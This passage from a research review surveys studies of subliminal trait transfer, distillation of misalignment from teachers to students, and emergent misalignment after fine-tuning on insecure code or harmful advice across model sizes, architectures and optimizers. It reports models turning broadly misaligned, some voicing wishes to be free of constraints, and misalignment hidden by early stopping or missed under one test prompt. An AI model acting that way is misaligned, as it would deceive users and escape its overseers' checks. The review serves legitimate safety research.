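Transfer occurred more often than chance in every row, even between different architectures. It was far stronger when the student and teacher were copies of the same pretrained model. In the OLMo family, sharing only the weights from before pretraining produced no more transfer than sharing neither those weights nor the pretraining text. So sharing weights seems to matter more after pretraining than before it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared starting weights. These results contradict that claim, but they support the weaker one that sharing starting weights makes transfer stronger.

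A trait can pass between models through simple statistics of the data. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the training sequences with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. Pythia models trained on these sequences still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer, compared with 5% to 36% for OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers largely eliminated the effect in instruction-tuned models. The signal may therefore lie partly in number frequencies, which different models could link to the same animals, and partly in finer patterns that only a near-copy of the teacher can use.

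Two teachers with similar measured preferences can pass them on to their students to different degrees. In a related experiment, the teachers learned from synthetic documents to prefer bears. They were about equally biased whether the statements about bears came at the start or the end of each document, but their students acquired much less of the preference when the statements came at the start.

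*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured every combination of teacher trait and student answer. It found that training often strengthened traits in the student that were similar to the teacher's, as well as the teacher's own trait.

Transfer can also depend heavily on the surrounding prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The training prompts opened with an instruction identifying the student as ChatGPT. In one set of runs, when the test used the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. The rate was 13.0% with no instruction and 0.9% with Qwen's default instruction.

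In other students, the researchers applied the fine-tuned changes only at the word "Qwen" in the default instruction, which was enough to recover most of the effect. Under the one-step formula, a possible reason is that an opening instruction shared by training and testing makes $J(x)$ and $J(x')$ more alike, even if the questions have nothing in common. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model under only one instruction could therefore miss a trait that is strong under another. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on LoRA and disappears when all the weights are trained, but Tang and colleagues observed it with all the weights trained.

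### Separating the teacher from the data

When a student learns from a teacher's text, the text is both the data and the only source of the teacher's influence. Distillation allows the teacher and the text to vary separately, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. In the one-step formula, the teacher then acts through $g$, which is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, while the text acts through $x$.

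Askin and colleagues made teachers misaligned on one of their 12 combinations and trained students on harmless prompts in three ways. Some students were fine-tuned on the teacher's text after a filter removed harmful answers. Others were trained to match all of the teacher's probabilities on that text. In the third method, which was on-policy, the student wrote the text and the teacher only scored the tokens. The table gives the average rate of misaligned answers.

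| Model | Teacher | Fine-tuning on text | On-policy distillation | Matching all probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

On-policy distillation transferred a great deal of misalignment even though the students never saw any text written by the teacher. The final misalignment rates were almost the same when the researchers removed the students' occasional bad answers before each update, which left 80% to 85% of the text, so the students were not simply learning to repeat those answers.

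To compare the influence of the teacher and the data, the team used two misaligned models, one trained on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries. Each model served as the teacher with its own text and with the other's text, using the same prompts throughout. The table shows where the resulting Qwen students were misaligned.

| Teacher | Author of the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
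|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

Changing the text's author had little effect, while changing the teacher changed the whole pattern. The table also contains an exception to the rule that task matters more than topic. Students of the medical tutor were more misaligned on medical advice than on finance tutoring, which shares the teacher's task but not its domain.

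The data did affect how much misalignment the students acquired. When Llama students were trained to match all of the teacher's probabilities, their misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 71.5% with harmless prompts on many topics, but only to 31.8% with mathematics problems, although there were more than six times as many of these training examples. Mathematics problems probably had less effect because their solutions offer few points at which a misaligned teacher and an aligned student would choose different tokens, so $g$ is usually close to zero.

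The teacher's influence outweighed even that of openly harmful text. Askin and colleagues first made students misaligned by fine-tuning them on harmful answers without a teacher. They then trained the students on 800 of those answers with an aligned teacher supplying the probabilities. The misalignment rate fell from 75.3% to 3.3% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% in Qwen.

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the direction of misalignment and the data determine the amount. This applies to distillation, where the loss trains the student to match the teacher and the text only determines where the two are compared. In ordinary fine-tuning, the examples also supply the target answers, so the data influence both direction and amount. The two authors in the main comparison also answered the same prompts, so their texts may have been too similar to make much difference.

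## Whether architecture and size change how misalignment spreads

Fine-tuning on the same harmful examples makes some models broadly misaligned and barely affects others. The models differ in size and architecture, but they also differ in almost every aspect of their earlier training, so the cause is hard to identify.

### Insecure code in thirteen models

After reproducing emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein ran the same experiment on 12 open models from four families. Their abstract gives the sizes as 8 to 671 billion weights, but their full results include a model with 4 billion, which matches the 170-fold range they mention. For each model, they used LoRA to train one copy on insecure code and a control copy on secure code, with 5,400 examples each. Each copy completed the benchmark's 240 sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions for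 alignment from 0 to 10.

The table gives the control copy's average score minus the insecure-code copy's, so a positive number means insecure code made the model more misaligned. The sparse models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks called experts. Dense models use all their weights on every token.

| Model | Type | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Significant misalignment |
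|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | Sparse | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | Sparse | 1.34 | 2.29 | Seed 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Sparse | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Sparse | 0.11 | 0.35 | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 0.99 | 2.06 | Seed 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Dense | 0.33 | −0.37 | Neither |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Sparse | 0.34 | 1.00 | Seed 2 |
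| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Sparse | 0.29 | 0.24 | Neither |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Sparse | −1.46 | −0.48 | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 0.07 | No data | Not in seed 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dense | 0.22 | 0.18 | Neither |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dense | −0.28 | 0.28 | Neither |

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with the first seed. Five did with the second, including the same two, so single-seed studies of this effect call for caution.

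When GPT-4o is included, the effect size correlates with model size (r = 0.67). Schreiber and Goldstein treat model size as the main predictor, but they acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone could account for the correlation. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion weights. They also counted all of a sparse model's weights. If they had counted only the weights active for each token, the two 70-billion-weight Llama models would have been the largest open models in the study, and neither consistently became misaligned.

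### When misalignment appears during training

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one at which the insecure-code copy was not significantly more misaligned than the control. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by that checkpoint. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. Schreiber and Goldstein could not do this with GPT-4o, because OpenAI does not give users its intermediate checkpoints, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

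If misalignment develops late, a model can look resistant because its training stopped too soon. This study varied the learning rate across models according to a scaling rule but trained them all for about the same number of steps. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from how far each run continued after the model had learned the task.

A checkpoint that passes the test can still be unsafe. When system prompts encouraged bad behaviour, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained copy and 21% to 27% for the control. Early stopping seems to have hidden the misalignment in this model rather than prevented it. Early stopping worked better on DeepSeek-V3.1. With a prompt telling the model to be evil, the early-stopped copy was misaligned 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully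 trained copy and 36% for the control.

When the training data was reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 open models became misaligned, including the smallest. Size therefore predicted only how misaligned a model became in this experiment, though that correlation rose to 0.90. On average, misalignment appeared after 39% of the total improvement in training loss, so stopping early enough to avoid it meant giving up most of what the model would have learned of the task. Part of the difference from the code results is that several of the test sentences concern harm and safety, which are much closer to medicine than to code.

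### Size in other studies

Emergent misalignment has no general minimum model size. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. These datasets produced it in every model family and size tested.

The broadest comparison finds no clear relationship with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with one procedure and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Their measure is the increase in bad behaviour as a fraction of the largest increase possible:

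$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behaviour. They excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data, and they averaged $\Delta$ over behaviours and datasets.

| Model | Average $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
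| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The largest of these models has 70 billion weights, so the results are compatible with a sharp rise above 200 billion. But they also show that models of similar size can differ greatly. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since its capability test scores fell by 6.7 points. Domingues and colleagues used one seed per combination, so the small differences between scores in the middle of the table are the least reliable.

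Even within the Qwen3 family, experiments have given conflicting results on whether larger models become more misaligned. Domingues and colleagues found slightly less misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion one. Schreiber and Goldstein cite the opposite result from Chua and colleagues, who trained on medical data and measured about 42% misalignment in the larger model and at most 9% in the smaller. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that Qwen3 models became more willing to comply with harmful requests after learning repeatedly from their own outputs, with the word "Excellent" as an added cue. This effect also grew with size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The proposed reason is that larger models respond more strongly to their prompts, which gives self-distillation more to amplify. Fine-tuning on insecure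 code doesn't amplify a model's response to its prompt in this way, so the size effects in the two settings may have different causes.

### Evidence that mixtures of experts resist

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports that the sparser a model was, the less misaligned it became after training on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. It compares only three models, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each from a different developer. Three models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

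Yan, Xu and colleagues compared four dense models with sparse models from the same developers in *When Thinking Backfires* (2025). They fine-tuned the models on mathematics, not on harmful examples, and measured how often the models then gave harmful answers to harmful requests. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, for two of their five datasets. One is GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and the other contains longer solutions edited to show lazy reasoning, such as confirming a first guess without checking it.

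| Dense model | Sparse model | GSM8k, dense | GSM8k, sparse | Lazy reasoning, dense | Lazy reasoning, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.7 | −0.1 | 22.2 | 21.1 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | Phi3.5-MoE | 5.8 | 0.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | 11.3 | 14.2 | 7.7 | 36.0 |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMoE-7x1B | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 4.6 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that sparse models are less vulnerable. On average this holds for the three ordinary mathematics datasets, but the sparse models did worse on the two datasets with longer solutions. Mixtral, which is sparse, did worse than the dense Mistral on all five. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, and this low sparsity might explain why it gained no protection, but not why it did worse than Mistral.

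A ten-day hackathon project in January 2026 tested Nemotron-3-Nano, which has a more unusual architecture. It combines a mixture of experts with attention layers and Mamba layers. The Mamba layers carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. About 3 billion of the model's 30 billion weights are active at a time. The participants trained it on insecure or secure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and collected 42,000 responses from 35 checkpoints. The misalignment rate never exceeded 0.6%. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, nine of 10,800 responses expressed a wish to be free of constraints, and none did after training on secure code.

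The project used one seed per condition and had a language model judge responses from only nine checkpoints. It checked the other 26 by keyword search and manual inspection, which could have missed subtler misalignment. A larger problem is that insecure code often fails to misalign models of this size, whatever their architecture. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues, who found no misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B, a dense model about as large as Nemotron. The format of the data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes sharp drops in misalignment when researchers recast harmful advice as coding tasks, or the reverse, without changing the content. A model unaffected by insecure code could therefore still be vulnerable to the same kind of harm in another format.

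Qwen3.8-27B, the model that barely changed in the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, is also a Mamba hybrid. They suggest that LoRA may have missed much of the network, because it left the state-space pathway (the Mamba part) untouched in 48 of the 64 layers. The model's capability, coherence and refusal rate also hardly changed, which fits this explanation. But the same explanation cannot account for the Nemotron result, because full fine-tuning changed all of that model's weights.

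### How experts might contain the damage

In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called a router scores the experts for the current token and picks the best few. The layer's output is

$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{chosen}} r_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $r_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. An expert that the router does not choose has no effect on the output, so its weights receive no gradient from that token. The proposed explanation for resistance is that insecure code mainly changes the experts that handle code, while ordinary conversation passes through other experts that have hardly changed.

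If $x$ is code, $x'$ is a question about the model's wishes, and the two use different experts, then $J(x)$ and $J(x')$ in the one-step formula for fine-tuning have no overlap in the experts' weights. They can still overlap in the attention layers and the router, which every token uses, so separate experts would not contain misalignment that spreads through those parts.

Sparsity alone would not limit fine-tuning to a few experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token. If the router chose them at random, only about one expert in 600 would remain unused after 100 tokens, so fine-tuning would change nearly all of them. Each expert would receive less gradient than if every token used it, but Adam could largely cancel that difference by rescaling gradients. The explanation therefore requires experts that specialize by subject. The hackathon team did not measure which experts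 insecure code activated, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for Nemotron.

The strongest counter-evidence is that both models on Schreiber and Goldstein's own list that became misaligned consistently are mixtures of experts. Training on reckless medical advice also misaligned all the sparse models they tested, including three of the small ones that had resisted insecure code with at least one seed. Schreiber and Goldstein infer that size matters more than architecture, but their data cannot establish this because every open model they tested above 70 billion weights is sparse. A dense model as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 might have become even more misaligned.

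### What else differs between released models

Two released models with different architectures usually also differ in their pretraining text and post-training, and often in their optimizer. Any of these could produce a difference that looks architectural. Schreiber and Goldstein's results include pairs of models with the same architecture. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned with both seeds, but its base version, which has had no post-training, did so with only one. In Qwen3-30B, the base version became misaligned with one seed and the instruction-tuned version with neither. Post-training thus seems to raise susceptibility in one family and lower it in the other, although two seeds are too few to be sure.

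Differences in pretraining can also change how misalignment spreads. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned Qwen-Coder-32B but not the ordinary Qwen-32B, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on less code.

The same problem affects broader comparisons of safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 released models and ranked GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking as the safest. All three are mixtures of experts, but they also reason before they answer, and the paper attributes their safety to the reasoning. Yan and colleagues found that reasoning can have the opposite effect. Turning it on raised the rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 23.1% in the dense Qwen3-32B and from 7.4% to 14.1% in the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B. A comparison of these two models would therefore suggest that sparsity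 improves safety only when reasoning is on.

*aiXamine* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with versions of each that had the same base architecture but different further training. Versions of the same model often differed more in safety than models from different developers did. Architecture may still matter, but differences this large from other causes could easily hide its effect or be mistaken for it.

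### A controlled comparison

To isolate architecture, researchers would train a dense and a sparse model from random weights on the same text in the same order, with the same optimizer and post-training. They would then fine-tune both on insecure and on secure code, using several seeds, and compare the results at matched loss. A sparse model can match a dense one in total weights or in active weights but not in both, so the experiment needs at least two dense models. It would also need a second optimizer to detect interactions between optimizer and architecture. A second pretraining corpus would be needed too, since Bencomo and colleagues found that starting weights can shrink or preserve the differences between architectures.

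*Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses much of this control to study skills. The project trained 64 models from scratch, keeping the data order, seed, depth and width the same within each comparison and training some architectures on identical batches. It tested the models before any post-training, so post-training could not explain any differences. A study of values would need to change this, because much of what users see as a model's values comes from post-training.

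No published study appears to have applied this control to values or safety behaviour. The closest comparison is *PsychoSafe* (2026), which gave the dense Qwen3.5-27B and the sparse Qwen3.5-35B-A3B the same fine-tuning in how to refuse harmful requests. Across 22,971 tests with reworded or disguised requests, the sparse model complied 25 times and the dense one 9 times. On another safety test, under one of three prompts, the sparse model scored 41.0% and the dense one 26.5%. The refusals therefore spread in broadly similar ways, with small differences in both directions. The two models come from the same developer and generation, but their pretraining may not have been identical.

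Limited compute is one reason for the gap. Askin and colleagues say that repeating their pretraining experiment in natural language, at the scale needed for reliable statistics, would be computationally prohibitive. But a smaller version looks feasible. Tice and colleagues pretrained four models of 6.9 billion weights, and training on harmful advice can misalign models less than a tenth that size.

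## What the optimizer and training procedure contribute in language models

The optimizer used in pretraining limits a developer's choice of optimizer for fine-tuning. It shapes the model's starting weights, and fine-tuning with a different optimizer tends to erase more of what the model has learned than using the same one.

### The mark that pretraining leaves

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2-small twice on the same web text, once with AdamW and once with Muon. Muon reached a slightly lower test loss (2.974 against 3.010), and its weights had a different structure. The researchers measured this by stable rank. For a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_n$, it is

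$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix that stretches all $n$ directions equally has a stable rank of $n$, while one that acts almost entirely along a single direction has a stable rank near 1. The average stable rank of the network's linear layers was 66 with AdamW and 115 with Muon. Muon's higher average makes sense because the final weights are largely a sum of its evenly spread updates.

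The activations, which are the numbers that pass between layers, also differed. They were sparser in the AdamW model, meaning that more of them were close to zero. This could explain why the choice of optimizer matters again in fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix by $\Delta W$. Pretraining ended near a minimum of its loss, so a small change has almost no first-order effect on that loss. Liu, Wang and Zhang approximate the remaining increase, which is their measure of forgetting, by

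$$\tfrac12\,\text{average of }\|\Delta W x\|^2$$

where $x$ is the layer's input on pretraining text. An update therefore causes little forgetting if it barely changes the layer's outputs on old text.

Adam changes all the weights by roughly similar amounts. If no weight changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no output can change by more than $\varepsilon\|x\|_1$, where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. GPT-2-small passes 768 activations between its layers. When $x$ has Euclidean length 1, $\|x\|_1$ is 1 if only one activation is non-zero and about 28 if all 768 are equally large, so the same update could change an output 28 times as much in the second case. The corresponding limit for Muon's updates depends on the Euclidean length, which is the same in both cases, so sparse activations protect a model against Adam's updates in particular.

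Liu, Wang and Zhang prove that matching the optimizers gives close to the least possible forgetting for a given amount of learning. The proof assumes that activations follow this pattern closely, which real networks do only roughly. To test this, they fine-tuned both GPT-2 models on instructions, mathematics and code at many learning rates, and compared each checkpoint's loss on the new task with its loss on the original web text. The pretraining optimizer gave the better trade-off in all six combinations of model and task. AdamW also gave the best trade-off on Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with it, but there was no suitable Muon-pretrained model of that size for the reverse test.

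SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more than the matched optimizer did. In a linear model, gradient descent makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the new data. The SGD result suggests that in a language model, small weight changes can still cause large changes in behaviour.

### Two results on LoRA

In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found the same mismatch in larger models. They pretrained two models with 561 million weights on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam, and tuned them to similar scores on general benchmarks. They then fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. The table gives each model's final perplexity as a fraction of its perplexity before fine-tuning, so lower is better.

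| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all weights were trained, each model did better with the optimizer used to pretrain it. LoRA reduced the gap between the optimizers by 39% on the Muon-pretrained model and by 78% on the Adam-pretrained model. LoRA made both optimizers perform worse on the latter, and the gap shrank mainly because Adam's performance fell more than Muon's.

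Qu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the optimizers' implicit biases. For a linear model with one training input $x$ and target $y$, they prove that sign descent, a stand-in for Adam, and idealized Muon end at

$$W_{\text{sign}}=\frac{y\,\mathrm{sign}(x)^\top}{\|x\|_1},\qquad W_{\text{Muon}}=\frac{y\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

when they start from zero and their steps gradually shrink. In the two-weight model, Muon's solution is the same as gradient descent's, since a matrix with a single row has only one singular value.

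A mismatched model did best at a lower learning rate than a matched one, and its best result was still worse. This indicates that a mismatched optimizer damages existing knowledge rather than just slowing learning. Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on mathematics and tested it on commonsense questions, which the fine-tuning data did not cover.

| Llama 2-7B | Mathematics | Commonsense |
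|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Not given | 63.5% |
| All weights, Adam | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| All weights, Muon | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6% | 56.9% |

When all the weights were trained, models trained with Muon learned less mathematics and forgot more than models trained with Adam. On the mathematics and coding tasks, Muon moved the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as far from their pretrained direction as Adam did.

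The two papers seem to disagree about LoRA. In this table, LoRA preserves more commonsense ability than full fine-tuning with either optimizer. Liu, Wang and Zhang report that for every LoRA checkpoint in their GPT-2 experiments, some checkpoint from full fine-tuning had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They argue that LoRA is commonly believed to forget less because comparisons use only the learning rate at which each method learns best. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate.

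Qu and colleagues chose the learning rates in their table by performance on the new task, so this explanation could account for their Adam results, where LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but also learned less mathematics. It fits the Muon results less easily, because there LoRA both learned more and forgot less. The reading most consistent with these results is that LoRA helps when the optimizers are mismatched, but its advantage with a matched optimizer may disappear once full fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate.

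LoRA's rank sets how many directions each update can use. Qu and colleagues found that forgetting with Adam rises with rank at a fixed learning rate, while Liu, Wang and Zhang found that higher ranks give a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Both can be true, because a higher-rank model may forget more simply by learning more.

### Whether Muon learns patterns or memorizes

Fine-tuning each model with the optimizer used to pretrain it doesn't settle which optimizer is better overall. Before fine-tuning, the Muon-pretrained GPT-2 had the lower loss on all three new tasks, including mathematics, where its loss was 3.20 and the other model's was 3.51. After each model was fine-tuned with its own optimizer, the Muon model's loss was still clearly lower on instructions and slightly lower on code, but slightly higher on mathematics.

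Liu, Wang and Zhang suspected that models trained with Muon start memorizing examples before learning the patterns they share. They mixed ordinary text with sequences of randomly shuffled tokens, which a model could predict only by memorizing them. They then gave each trained model 128 tokens from a training sequence and checked whether it produced the next eight exactly.

| Optimizer | Ordinary text | Shuffled text | Training loss |
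|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.14 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.44 |
| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.31 |

The comparison is not at matched loss, but Muon had the lowest training loss, so too little training cannot explain its lower accuracy on ordinary text. The ordering fits Dragutinović and colleagues' finding that SGD learns rules shared by many examples before more specific ones. However, a model can also reproduce ordinary training text from memory, so the first column does not measure pattern learning alone.

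These results suggest that fine-tuning a Muon-pretrained model with Muon would cause the least forgetting, but the model might learn less from a small fine-tuning set. They also complicate Ruan and colleagues' finding that models pretrained with Muon did better after fine-tuning with Adam, because the mismatch between optimizers could have hidden some of Muon's advantage.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds that models pretrained with Muon do better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with AdamW when pretraining data are limited, but that this advantage reverses as the data grow. Results from GPT-2-small may not carry over to large models pretrained with Muon or its variants, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

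### Forgetting earlier safety training

A model can lose its safety training the same way it loses commonsense ability. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this loss as catastrophic forgetting. After fine-tuning on harmless datasets of school mathematics, sentiment classification or code, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B complied with harmful requests more often. Adding harmful examples to the data increased compliance further.

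*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) explains how this can happen even if the first fine-tuning steps don't affect safety. The gradient on mathematics problems may at first be perpendicular to the directions in weight space on which safe behaviour depends. As the weights change, the gradient turns, and later steps can move the weights along those directions. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage to safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time early in training. Doubling the length of a short run would then multiply this lower bound by 16.

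Forgetting may also explain part of emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from the same online chemistry questions, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Fine-tuning on either dataset made models broadly misaligned, but the downvoted answers had a larger effect. Bad advice is unlikely to explain the misalignment from the upvoted answers, so forgetting is a plausible cause. The larger effect of the downvoted answers suggests that the content of the answers also matters.

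The evidence that fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer reduces forgetting comes from loss on web text and from commonsense questions, not from refusals or moral choices, so it does not show that this method would protect a model's values. Safety training also comes after pretraining, often with different data and a different objective, so the changes it makes may not have the same structure as the pretrained weights. Reducing forgetting could also make it harder for a developer to remove a bad disposition that the model learned earlier.

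### Four meanings of "the optimizer"

Claims about what "the optimizer" does to values often concern some other part of the training procedure. Leaving out momentum, a training run repeats the step

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,P_t\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

for $T$ steps. The update rule determines the preconditioner $P_t$, and is what distinguishes SGD, Adam and Muon. The schedule determines how the learning rate $\eta_t$ changes over time. The stopping time is $T$, and the training objective is $L$, the quantity that training tries to lower.

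The two-weight model shows how these differ. Its loss on the example with input (2,1) and target 2 is $\tfrac12(2a+b-2)^2$. Start at $a=b=0$, and change one part of the procedure at a time:

| Change to the procedure | $a$ | $b$ | Output on (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: gradient descent until the model fits | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Update rule: use sign descent | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Schedule: halve the learning rate partway through | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
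| Stopping time: stop halfway to the solution | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Objective: add the penalty $\tfrac52(a^2+b^2)$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The learning rate schedule makes no difference here because gradient descent moves along a straight line, so a lower learning rate only means it takes longer to reach the same point. In a deep network, the path can bend, and the learning rate can affect where training settles. Stopping early and adding the penalty lead to the same weights, so no one could tell from the trained model alone which was used.

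Changing the objective may also change a model's values, but this is not implicit bias if the new loss itself favors the difference. On-policy distillation, for example, uses a different objective, and Askin and colleagues found that it can transmit misalignment through harmless prompts.

### Schedules and stopping times

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different learning-rate schedule could produce a less misaligned model from the same harmful data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the rate along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, after warm-up periods of different lengths. Others raised and lowered the rate repeatedly.

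For each pair of runs, they checked whether the run with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score, which would suggest it had found a better solution. They recorded the largest difference in alignment score within a pair, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test questions | Number | Largest difference in alignment | Largest difference in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original emergent misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
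| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Questions about harm | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The researchers found no run with clearly better alignment at the same or lower loss. Differences in alignment almost disappeared with more questions, although with only 24, one schedule might seem to have prevented a good deal of misalignment. Taking the largest difference among many pairs tends to pick out random error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

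Training loss predicted misalignment much better than the type of schedule did. Across the runs, the correlation between loss and the alignment score on the 320 questions was 0.84, so models that fitted the harmful data better were more misaligned. A schedule that left the model with a higher loss might therefore appear to protect its values when it only had the same effect as stopping training early.

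The result covers only one model, one harmful dataset and LoRA fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their schedules may not have reached meaningfully different minima. Update rules such as Adam and SGD can also lead to different solutions under the same schedule, so failing to find a better schedule is not evidence that all optimizers would produce the same values.

### What was already present before fine-tuning

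The same study gives a larger role to the starting weights and the data. The researchers recorded each test question's activations in the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, before the harmful fine-tuning. They projected these activations onto 150 random directions, then fitted a regression to predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to each question would be. On held-out questions, the activations explained 22% to 52% of the variance, depending on the model, dataset and type of activation.

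This variance is between questions, so the result helps explain why a misaligned model gives harmful answers to some questions and not others. It does not show that starting weights account for 20% to 50% of whether a model becomes misaligned. The regression also requires an already fine-tuned model's scores on some of the questions.

A simpler comparison, between the pretrained and fine-tuned models' scores on individual questions, found a weaker link, with an average correlation of about 0.3 (roughly 9% of the variance). How a model represents a question thus seems to carry information about its later answers that its earlier answers do not.

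Zhang and colleagues also compared how fine-tuning changed the activations on training prompts and on test questions. The changes were similar, and more so for test questions whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts. In the middle layer they examined, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% when they used random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%.

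This broadly matches the one-step formula for fine-tuning, which predicts that a change spreads further between inputs that share features. But the formula uses derivatives rather than activations, and a shift in activations may not produce a harmful answer. All three combinations of model and data behind these results also used models from the Qwen2.5 family.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference data

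Language models often go through supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to imitate example answers, and then preference optimization, which trains them on pairs of answers with one marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through both stages. At many checkpoints, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral.

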